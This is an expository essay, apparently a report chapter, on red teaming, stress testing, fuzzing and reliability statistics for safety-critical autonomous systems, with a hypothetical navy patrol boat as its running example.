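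Real teams will rarely complement each other so neatly. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling to examine how much difference two real methods make. In that experiment, researchers trained half of 88 computer science students to check code by reading it and the other half to test it by running it. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that real engineers had made. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

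The two groups often missed different faults. About 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another that 28% of the testers missed. The table shows the share of faults that everyone in a group would miss. The column for ten people extends the paper's calculation for two.

| Who searches | Two people, if misses were independent | Two people, from the data | Ten people, from the data |
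|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers only | 18.1% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Testers only | 23.3% | 30.6% | 7.6% |
| Equal numbers of each | 20.6% | 18.9% | 0.1% |

A mixed pair leaves fewer faults than two checkers, even though the average checker is better than the average tester. With ten people the difference is much larger, because most of the faults ten testers leave are a few that nearly all testers miss. The students worked alone, so these results are calculated from individual miss rates, not measured in real groups. There were only 16 faults, and the figures for ten people are rough because they depend heavily on the hardest few.

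The benefit also varied between the two programs. In one, the covariance was negative and the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still beat two people of either kind. Different methods can therefore be worth combining even if they share some blind spots.

Using one method twice can be better than mixing two. If one method missed 10% of every kind of fault and another missed 60%, using the better one twice would leave 1% of faults, and using each once would leave 6%. The 2000 paper by Littlewood and colleagues gives another example from the railway data, where checkers were poor at finding faults in the codes for train routes. It estimates that if half of all faults were of this type, two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair, leaving 19.2% against 19.4%. But this estimate treats all faults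 of one type as equally hard to find. With the miss rates for individual faults, the mixed pair would do better, leaving about 19% against about 23%.

If the methods are about equally good, the paper recommends spreading effort across them as evenly as possible. A sponsor can make them roughly equal by giving more time to the weaker one.

AI laboratories recruit chemists and other specialists partly hoping to get this kind of variety. But people from different fields add little if they find the same things difficult. A radio engineer and a software engineer, for example, may both not know when fishing boats leave the harbour. A sponsor can also create differences by varying what each team is allowed to know, as the missile defence agency did when it had some teams work without classified information. The navy could give one team the patrol boat's design and another only a rented dinghy and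 a view of the channel.

### What a crowd adds

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It can bring in people with skills the sponsor would not have thought to look for, which is probably worth more than the extra hours of testing. Suppose each outsider has a 1% chance of thinking of the three dinghies that can hold the patrol boat still. If 200 outsiders think independently, the probability that they all miss this attack is only about 13%.

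A crowd can't make up for information that none of its members has. If nobody outside the programme knows that the boat follows a shore beacon when satellite navigation fails, inviting another thousand people is unlikely to help. The sponsor could publish the design, but smugglers would read it too. DARPA could let hackers at a convention attack its quadcopter partly because the aircraft's code was already public. A military sponsor that admits only people with security clearances protects its secrets but draws its crowd from a narrower population with more similar training.

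The Pentagon's AI office piloted crowdsourced red teaming on medical chatbots and reported the pilot around January 2025. Medicine suits a crowd better than harbour defence does, because the armed forces employ many doctors and nurses who can recognise bad advice, while only a few people know any one harbour well. Organisers of any such exercise need to record who examined each area and found nothing, as well as the number of findings. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a hundred people found more than five well-chosen ones would have.

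AI agents may soon make it cheaper to use many testers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions written from the same specification. The navy could have ten AI agents search the patrol boat's code. Ten agents using the same model would probably be more like ten graduates of one course than ten people from different professions, so the navy would do better to use several models and give them different methods.

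### Duplicates, and who merges the findings

In the example of the 100 faults, each cyber team finds 50 on average, and 41 of those are found by both. The navy therefore pays for a second team and gets nine new findings. Someone must also work out which reports describe the same fault, which is hard if one team reports that the boat stopped and the other reports that its radar lost a contact. A cyber team and the team with the harbour pilot would share only nine findings and would find 91 faults between them.

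Heavy overlap can also give false reassurance. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The same method applied to the two cyber teams gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 faults in total. The teams have found 59 different faults, so the navy would conclude that about two remain, when in fact 41 do. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and some are harder to find than others.

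Requiring agreement between teams can also leave faults unrepaired. Suppose the navy hires three similar cyber teams and, to avoid chasing false alarms, repairs only what at least two of them report. It will repair half the faults on average, the same as if it had hired one team. If it acts on every correct report, it will repair about 63%. Voting suits programs that must give one answer immediately, but a red team's finding can be valuable because nobody else noticed it.

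Somebody therefore has to check the findings that only one team reports and decide which matter. The programme office knows the boat best but has the most reason to dismiss an awkward report from a single team, especially if two others found nothing. The teams themselves may defend their own findings. A better choice would be a small group that reports outside the programme and includes both an engineer who knows the design and someone who knows the harbour. This group could also notice when findings from different teams combine into a worse attack. For example, if one team finds that jamming makes the boat follow its shore beacon, and another finds that a cheap transmitter can imitate the beacon, smugglers could use both weaknesses to steer the boat.

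## Automated attack on safety-critical software

The navy cannot hire several red teams for every monthly update of its patrol boat, but it can run automated attacks on a copy of the boat's software every night. Some attack programs search a simulator for sequences of events that end in an accident. Others use fuzzing, which means running the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for failures. Both methods try far more combinations than a human team could, but only within limits that people set.

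### Searching for a likely collision

Large aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their height. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks, run in simulation, on prototypes of ACAS X, a replacement that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing. The aim was to find near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

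A simulator can easily produce a near collision, because a simulated pilot can always swerve towards another aircraft too late for anyone to react. Designers learn little from that. Lee and colleagues therefore searched for the most probable route to a near collision, using a method that Lee and others had introduced in 2015. It relies on reinforcement learning. At each step the attacking program picks a disturbance x, which in this case means the manoeuvres the pilots make of their own accord, and receives a reward R:

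- R = log p(x | s) while the encounter continues
- R = R_E if the encounter ends in a near collision
- R = −d if it ends without one

Here p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance in situation s, R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Including d lets the program rank an attempt that missed by 300 feet above one that missed by 3,000.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so of the routes that end in a near collision, the most probable scores highest. A route that needs one manoeuvre with a probability of one in 1,000 loses 6.9 points. It scores higher than a route that needs two manoeuvres with a probability of one in 100 each, which loses 9.2. The bonus has to be large enough that the program looks for a near collision first and improves its probability afterwards.

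A search starts with two aircraft whose positions and speeds come from a statistical model of radar data covering US airspace. For each second of flight, the program gives the simulator a number that determines what the pilots do next. The simulator outputs how probable those manoeuvres were, whether the aircraft came too close, and by how much they missed. The first attempts are essentially random. The program then retries high-scoring opening sequences more often, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. After 2,000 attempts it outputs the best sequence, which engineers can replay exactly. The search doesn't use the internal workings of ACAS X, which the FAA supplied without readable source code.

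The search could not make the simulated pilots ignore instructions. Each began to follow the first instruction after five seconds and any later one after three. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction too late, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

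### What the search found in ACAS X

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Lee and colleagues separately compared the search with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then chose the manoeuvres, so the 18% is not the system's failure rate. Most of the failures needed combinations of manoeuvres that pilots rarely fly. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it overstated the chance of some sudden manoeuvres. In much larger simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with the existing system, TCAS.

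One failure with three aircraft came from a flaw in the design. The aircraft coordinate in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. With three, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction and kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without any hint from them, which is some evidence that the method works.

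In response to other findings, the designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then have given more unnecessary alerts. The search can't determine how many unnecessary alerts pilots should tolerate.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program only when one failed and the other did not. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each system's failures, it found 28 near collisions that only ACAS X allowed and 39 that only TCAS allowed. The navy could use the same technique to compare this month's patrol boat software with last month's and look for situations that only the new version handles badly.

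Lee and colleagues were not independent of the ACAS X project. They were part of its validation team, and one of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to introduce the system in 2012. An automatic search offers some protection because nobody picks the individual manoeuvres, so nobody can steer them away from an embarrassing weakness. But people still build the simulator and write the reward function, and those choices can also steer the search.

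### A self-driving truck

Researchers had previously tried such searches on road vehicles mostly using simple academic driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The attacking program added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in ahead.

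They compared it with random simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on random error patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30% of the model's output, retrains the model on that output, and repeats. Both attacking methods had about 1,000 training runs before the tests in the table.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
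|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | None | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing mostly repeated one pattern of failure, despite its far better results in the table. Its collisions also involved much less probable errors than those from the diffusion method, although it is supposed to find probable ones. Some of the errors it learned to add before a collision were in the wrong direction and did nothing to cause it. A team with a week of computing time might start with adaptive stress testing to see whether the truck can fail at all, then use the diffusion method to find more varied and realistic failures.

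In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues blamed the planner for the other five. They took the size of the errors from a safety requirement instead of measuring a real sensor, and they did not test whether the failures would occur on a road. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, funded the work, and three of its employees were co-authors.

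Researchers are applying similar methods to other vehicles. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that makes surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car copes well. Those vehicles can be simulated or real ones on a test field. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing for ships, where the disturbances might be weather, sensor noise or hostile craft.

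### Fuzzing each new version

A fuzzer does not need a model of the sea or sky. To attack the patrol boat's radio, it could take a valid message, change a few bytes and send the result to the program that reads messages. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. If a changed message reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that this feedback takes the fuzzer gradually deeper into a program. Engineers also insert automatic checks that stop the program when, for example, it reads memory it should not, because many errors would otherwise cause no visible crash.

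OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google, does this continuously for widely used open-source software. It regularly rebuilds each project from its current code and attacks it again, and developers can also fuzz a proposed change before accepting it. When an input causes a failure, the service saves the input, reports the failure to the developers and later checks whether their repair works. Developers can then add the input to the project's permanent tests, so that they notice if the same bug returns. A red team's report on the boat's false beacon gives no such protection unless somebody turns the attack into a test.

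*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had been fuzzing its own and open-source software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. Many of those projects already had skilled developers and ordinary tests, so the results are good evidence that repeated automated attack finds faults that people miss. They don't show how many of the bugs an enemy could have used.

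### Breaking a live service on purpose

Some internet companies go further and cause failures in services that customers are using, a practice called fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random, so engineers have to build a service that keeps working when servers fail. Live tests reveal problems that a test copy might not reproduce, such as a backup server that nobody has configured for real traffic.

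This is reasonable for a video service because it has many spare servers, engineers can stop the experiment within minutes, and the worst result is usually an interrupted film. A fielded weapon or aircraft seldom has those advantages. If testers switch off a flight computer over a town and the backup fails, they cannot undo the crash. A test on a patrol boat might leave the harbour unguarded or show a watching smuggler how to disable the boat.

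Engineers can inject the same faults in a simulator, on a laboratory bench with the boat's real computers, or at sea with a crewed boat alongside. DARPA's helicopter flew under attack only after ground tests, with people on board who could take over. The navy could make the trials gradually more realistic, but some differences from normal service would remain.

### Why the next bug costs more

Böhme and Falk used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 programs and examine what a sponsor gains by adding machines. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. In one set of programs, 512 machines would find in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine took five hours and 40 minutes to find. But finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines.

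Suppose, as a simplified case, that one in 1,000 random inputs triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 triggers the second and one in 100,000 triggers the third. A fuzzer will typically need about 1,000 inputs to find the first bug, 10,000 to find the second and 100,000 to find the third. Each new bug takes ten times as much work as the last, but finding the first one again still takes only about 1,000 inputs.

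Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has repaired those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines should find at most five more in a month. This favours a defender who searches first. However, the result applies to one kind of fuzzer at a time, and an attacker with a different method may find bugs that Google's fuzzer would rarely reach.

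The researchers simulated 512 machines by dividing the recorded times by 512. This assumes that the machines share discoveries instantly, so 512 real machines would take longer. The pattern also had exceptions. During a three-month run on one program, the fuzzer suddenly began reaching more new code after a slower period, so a week with few discoveries does not guarantee that later weeks will also have few.

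For the patrol boat, the result suggests using a modest number of machines to repeat known attacks after every update. Once new findings become rare, a new method would probably help the navy more than doubling the machines, just as a harbour pilot would help it more than another cyber team.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has not seen

A fuzzer that finds no bugs still leaves useful evidence about how much it has missed. *STADS* (2018), a paper by Böhme, borrows a method from ecology, where a biologist who keeps catching species only once can expect to find others. In a program, a "species" might be a particular path through the code. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show something new is

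U = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs tried. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and seen five behaviours exactly once, the estimate is five in a million. On average, about 200,000 more inputs should pass before the next new behaviour. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would reach it in a little over three minutes, so the number is less reassuring than it sounds.

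If the fuzzer has found no errors, any input that causes a detectable error must produce a new behaviour. The estimate is therefore also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause such an error. Most new behaviours are harmless, so the true chance may be much lower.

A related estimate indicates when to stop fuzzing. In a week-long attack on an image library, a fuzzer tried 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408, with no crashes. It found about 98% of the estimated total on the first day, and the next six days added two percentage points.

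Böhme notes that these estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the inserted checks can recognise. If the patrol boat's fuzzer never produces messages longer than 200 bytes, the estimate does not cover a bug that takes a 300-byte message to trigger. The estimates also rely on the fuzzer choosing inputs in the same way throughout, but many fuzzers change their method in response to earlier results. In the image library, a forecast made after ten minutes predicted that code coverage would be about 72% five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83%.

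The estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs, not an enemy's. A smuggler who has found the one message that crashes the boat's radio will send that message first. (Proving that a failure is extremely rare in operation raises further statistical problems.)

### AI models as bug finders

During 2025 and 2026, AI models became much more useful for finding flaws by using the meaning of the code, which ordinary fuzzers do not do. An AI agent can read the code, find a function that relies on a message length that no other function checks, write an input to test this, and revise the input if nothing happens. Models can also draft repairs and write the small programs that connect a fuzzer to new code, a job that used to take an engineer's time.

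Böhme and Falk's result concerns running more of the same search, so it does not predict how many bugs an AI model will find. The model may quickly find a bug that random changes would take years to trigger, but it may also miss one that a fuzzer would find by accident. The navy therefore has reason to use both.

Attackers can use the same models, so there is less time to repair a flaw after somebody finds it. People still have to test the repairs and decide which reported flaws are real, and open-source developers have complained about convincing AI-written reports of bugs that do not exist. A programme office could reasonably require each report to include an input that reproduces the failure.

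### Questioning a robot's assumptions

Fuzzing and stress testing attack finished software. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and robots challenge the robot's description of its task before it acts. This method is closer to hazard analysis than to playing an enemy.

The description lists the situations a robot may meet and the actions it can take. The red side first considers what could happen after each action. It then questions the conditions required before an action and the results expected afterwards. For the patrol boat's order to return home, it might ask whether the harbour entrance is always open and how the boat would detect that it had arrived. Finally, it asks broader questions, such as whether anyone outside the team has records of past failures. The blue side revises the description, and the process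 repeats.

Sheetz and colleagues tried this on eight imaginary settings, including a lunar habitat, household cleaning and a nuclear attack. With the revised descriptions, a planning program solved 350 of 400 tasks that included possible failures. It solved all 50 household repair tasks but only 32 of the 50 nuclear attack tasks. They studied one setting for longer, and the suggestions there began to repeat after about six rounds.

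They also ran 12 trials with real robots, which handled the hazards correctly in ten. The other two failed because changes in lighting affected how a robot recognised colours. Better questions about the task might have prompted someone to test the robot's vision in different light, but they would not have fixed it.

A simple chatbot asked the questions, ChatGPT proposed changes, and one of the paper's authors picked a few at each stage, so the experiment was less of a joint effort by people and robots than its name suggests. Sheetz and colleagues plan to recruit independent experts. The experiment shows that structured questions can improve a poor description, but it does not compare them with an ordinary safety review or show that they uncover what an experienced operator would know.

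### What the harbour pilot still has to supply

Automated attacks need mission knowledge before they start, because someone has to use it to build the simulator. Lee and colleagues had radar records of real air traffic for their two-aircraft encounters, but for three aircraft they used an artificial arrangement in which all three flew towards one point. The navy would need similar records of traffic in its harbour, and a harbour pilot to explain patterns such as half the fishing fleet leaving within 20 minutes at dawn.

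Someone also has to define failure precisely enough for a program to recognise it. The Department of Defense lists incomplete, subjective and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. If the navy's search counts only collisions as failures, a patrol boat that stops safely for three dinghies while a fourth enters the harbour will score well. An officer who knows what the boat is for would add "an unidentified craft passes the boat" to the definition.

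The choice of disturbances matters just as much. A search that varies only waves and sensor noise will never test the dinghies. Even if programmers include them, a reward based on ordinary harbour traffic will steer the search away from this attack, because three dinghies hardly ever cross a patrol boat's bow one after another by chance, although smugglers can arrange it whenever they like. For deliberate attacks, the navy could replace the probability in the reward with an estimate of the money, skill and time the smugglers would need. The harbour police could help with that estimate, since they know what it costs to borrow a dinghy and how many people would take part.

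## How much a failed attack proves

If the navy's red teams and nightly attack programs find nothing new in the patrol boat for a month, the navy will want to turn that result into a probability that the boat will fail. The best-known target for such a probability comes from civil aviation and is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an airliner's systems together may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours. About 100 failure conditions could each cause an accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

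The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a critical system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once over 30 years. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology to protect against an enemy, even though simpler designs would better protect against the machine's own faults. The navy might accept a much weaker target for its boat, but it would check the boat against that target in the same way.

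### Three billion hours without a failure

Take a machine that fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−λt) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λt = 2.996, so the upper limit is

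λ ≈ 3 / t

For a rate of one failure per billion hours, t is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running at once would need about 340 years, and one failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

The calculation assumes that the test conditions match real use, that the software does not change, and that testers notice every failure. If the boats spend the whole test in calm water, the result does not apply to winter storms. If testers notice only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/t. Unnoticed failures are a danger with patrol boats, because nobody may ever learn about a dinghy that a boat missed.

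### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the test. They worked at NASA, where flight control software typically reads new inputs at least ten times a second. To keep the probability of failure to one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the software can fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

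Testing would still take too long if developers repaired bugs as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Rare bugs take longest to appear, which is also why each new bug takes a fuzzer more work to find than the last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

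Using several separately written versions of the software does not solve the problem either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions failed independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

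Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. But systems that handle inputs this rarely usually take longer than a tenth of a second to process each one, and a vehicle that steers itself handles inputs much more often than once a day.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

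t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean run of 1,000 hours therefore gives even odds of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. Even odds of a billion more clean hours would require a billion clean hours first. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists, but argue that nobody could know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

### The same problem on the road

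*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. It used the rates at which American drivers kill, injure and crash to calculate how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it was no worse, or 20% better. Its estimates of how long this would take assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show the rate is no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
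|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

Rarer harms are harder to measure. Within a season, the navy could measure how often its boats scrape a pontoon, but not how often they kill a swimmer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND model relies on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the table, because the failure-free distances do not use that distribution, and a fleet that drove 11 billion miles at the improved rate would cause about 99 deaths, which is not a small number. In December 2025 the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the report dated because later work had explored further limits to such calculations.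 Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the questions, calculations and answers still hold. Both can be right, because Koopman's limits are further reasons to doubt a claim that the cars are safe.

### What an update does to the evidence

Each failure-free hour is recorded on one version of the software. If the navy runs twenty patrol boats constantly and updates them every month, it collects about 14,600 hours on each version. With no failures, those hours support a claim of less than one failure in about 4,900 hours. If the navy counted only hours on the current version, 30 years of operation would not improve that figure.

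Counting test hours from before a repair is risky, even though most of the code is the same. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can add a new fault that makes the software less reliable by any amount, and only a long run without failure afterward gives high confidence that it has not. In some large systems with long histories of repair, the next repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

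Compartments like those on DARPA's helicopter can keep some of the old evidence valid after a software update, because engineers could argue that a new camera program had not changed the steering.

### Why a red team cannot supply a failure rate

A red team searches for the worst cases it can think of, which finds faults much faster than waiting for them. But the 3/t rule needs a fair sample of real use. If a team makes 300 attacks and all of them fail, the rule puts the success rate of attacks below 1%, but only if the 300 were a random sample of the attacks that smugglers will make. The team may have tried 300 paint schemes, while the smugglers are planning to jam the radar. Littlewood and Strigini similarly consider stress testing much more useful for debugging software than for measuring how dependable it is.

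A failed attack is evidence against a weakness, and the evidence is stronger when the red team is better. In the table, the navy initially thinks there is a 50% chance that smugglers could exploit some weakness in the boat.

| Chance that the team would find such a weakness | Chance that one exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

An overbooked team that has never seen the boat might belong in the top row, while a team with the source code and several weeks to work might belong in the middle row or better. The navy could estimate a team's chance of finding a weakness by planting a few and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones. A 5% chance of an exploitable weakness might be good enough for a harbour patrol boat, but it is far higher than one in a billion.

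### Average risk and a chosen attack

Aviation's numbers also measure a different kind of risk. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance on aircraft system safety, averages the probability of a failure over all the hours that every aircraft of a type will fly. It lists gusts, lightning and bird strikes among the external events that engineers must consider, but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

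A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the conditions. For example, the boat's radio software might crash when a 48-bit message field contains one particular value out of about 281 trillion. If ten messages arrived every second and their values were effectively random, the boat would receive that value about once in 890,000 years. The fault would cause about 0.13 failures per billion hours, well within the aviation target, and ordinary use would almost certainly never reveal it.

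A smuggler who studies the code on a captured boat needs only one message to stop a boat. He can resend it each time the software restarts, and he can stop all twenty boats on the same night. Even one attack a year on a boat raises its failure rate to more than 100,000 times the aviation target. The original average was correct only for traffic that no attacker had chosen.

A red team that can read the code might find the same value in an afternoon. The navy could then fix the fault, but it still would not know how many others remained.

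### Adding earlier evidence

One reply to these arguments is that testers already know who built the software, how they built it, and what earlier analysis found. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a cautious way to combine such knowledge with road tests of autonomous vehicles. An assessor states only the belief she can justify, and the calculation then uses the worst case consistent with that belief.

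In a simplified example, design evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10 billion hours. She needs to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The least favourable assumption for the remaining 10% is that the failure rate is just above this target. She would then need about 830 million failure-free test hours instead of three billion. If the design evidence had justified 95% confidence at the start, she would have needed no test hours, and her claim would have depended entirely on that evidence.

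Such strong evidence is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every previous project. After ten successes, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at 11 in 12. A "success" here means that the product reached the required reliability, which could take years of use to establish. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Their method is more useful for moderate targets, which may be all that a patrol boat needs.

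Simulation can supply enormous numbers of test hours. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but warned that the main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that judges whether each result is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that makes the boat fail once in 100,000 hours, that doubt alone adds 100 times the aviation target to the expected failure rate, and running the same simulator for longer would not reduce it.

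### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. The top claim might be that an autonomous boat will not hit a swimmer. Smaller claims support it, such as that the boat detects swimmers and that it stops in time, and each has its own trials, proofs or analysis. A red team's failed attack can support one of these smaller claims, provided the argument includes what the team tried and what access it had.

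Sparrow and colleagues favor this approach for autonomous systems and cite a military precedent. The Pentagon fields equipment containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in 10 million, although testing could not confirm such figures. The comparison is limited because software usually lacks the safety margin that engineers can build into hardware, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. An engineer can make a casing thicker than necessary and expect it to survive ordinary loads, but software may handle a heavy load correctly and fail on a harmless-looking combination of inputs.

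The argument itself can also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do when expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates are "so often wrong", even without dishonesty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat some doubt about such claims as inevitable. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an emergency stop fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If she is wrong, the stop might fail every time, so a cautious reader can conclude only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1%.

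An assurance case gives a red team a specific argument to attack, although it does not remove the statistical limit. If two supposedly separate protections both depend on the shore beacon, the written argument makes that mistake easier to spot.

### Monitors and restricted conditions

The navy could also avoid needing such reliable software by adding a run-time monitor, a separate and usually simpler program or device that intervenes when the machine does something dangerous. Fasano and Silva propose one such monitor, which they call a sidecar. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encourages separate safety mechanisms.

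The patrol boat's main software might steer towards a collision once in 10,000 hours, and an automatic stop might fail on one such occasion in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the boat would collide once in 100 million hours. Testers could check the two figures with about 30,000 failure-free hours of the software and 30,000 failure-free trials of the stop. But they could not feasibly test whether the failures are independent, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about separate versions. A false beacon might also defeat both the software and the stop at once. If a pressure switch on the bow triggered the stop, an attacker would at least need a second method to defeat it.

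A very simple monitor might have no faults. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating proofs and good engineering practice as evidence that a monitor has no faults, instead of as evidence that it has a low failure rate. They called the chance that it has no faults the "probability of perfection". They also complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

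Restricting where and how the boat operates can allow a less demanding safety target. If the navy limits the boat to five knots and keeps swimmers out of the area, it might tolerate one collision in 10,000 hours. Twenty boats could support the claim that they meet this target by running for about two months without a collision, as long as nobody changed the software during that time. But an enemy can exploit restrictions. If the boat returns to port in fog, smugglers may wait for fog or make smoke.

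### Learned components

Machine learning makes evidence harder to collect and quicker to go out of date. Zhao and colleagues say that it rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so more of the assurance has to come from testing in operation. But retraining the boat's classifier on new pictures can change how it classifies old ones, so test hours from before the retraining lose much of their value.

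AMLAS, guidance published in 2021 by a group at the University of York, adapts assurance cases to machine learning. It sets out how to argue that a learned component is safe, from its safety requirements and training data to its testing and deployment. For the patrol boat, the argument would have to show that the pictures cover the craft, weather and light in this harbour. A red team could test that argument by looking for a hull that is missing from the pictures. The guidance makes such gaps easier to find, but even a good argument does not provide a measured failure rate.

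Monitors for learned components have a similar weakness. Some warn the operator when a new picture differs too much from the training data. A dinghy painted like a buoy may raise no warning, because the classifier has seen thousands of buoys. Comparing the label with the radar would work better, since a buoy should not be moving at six knots. The smugglers would then have to drift in slowly enough to pass for a loose buoy, which would give the sailor on shore more time to look.
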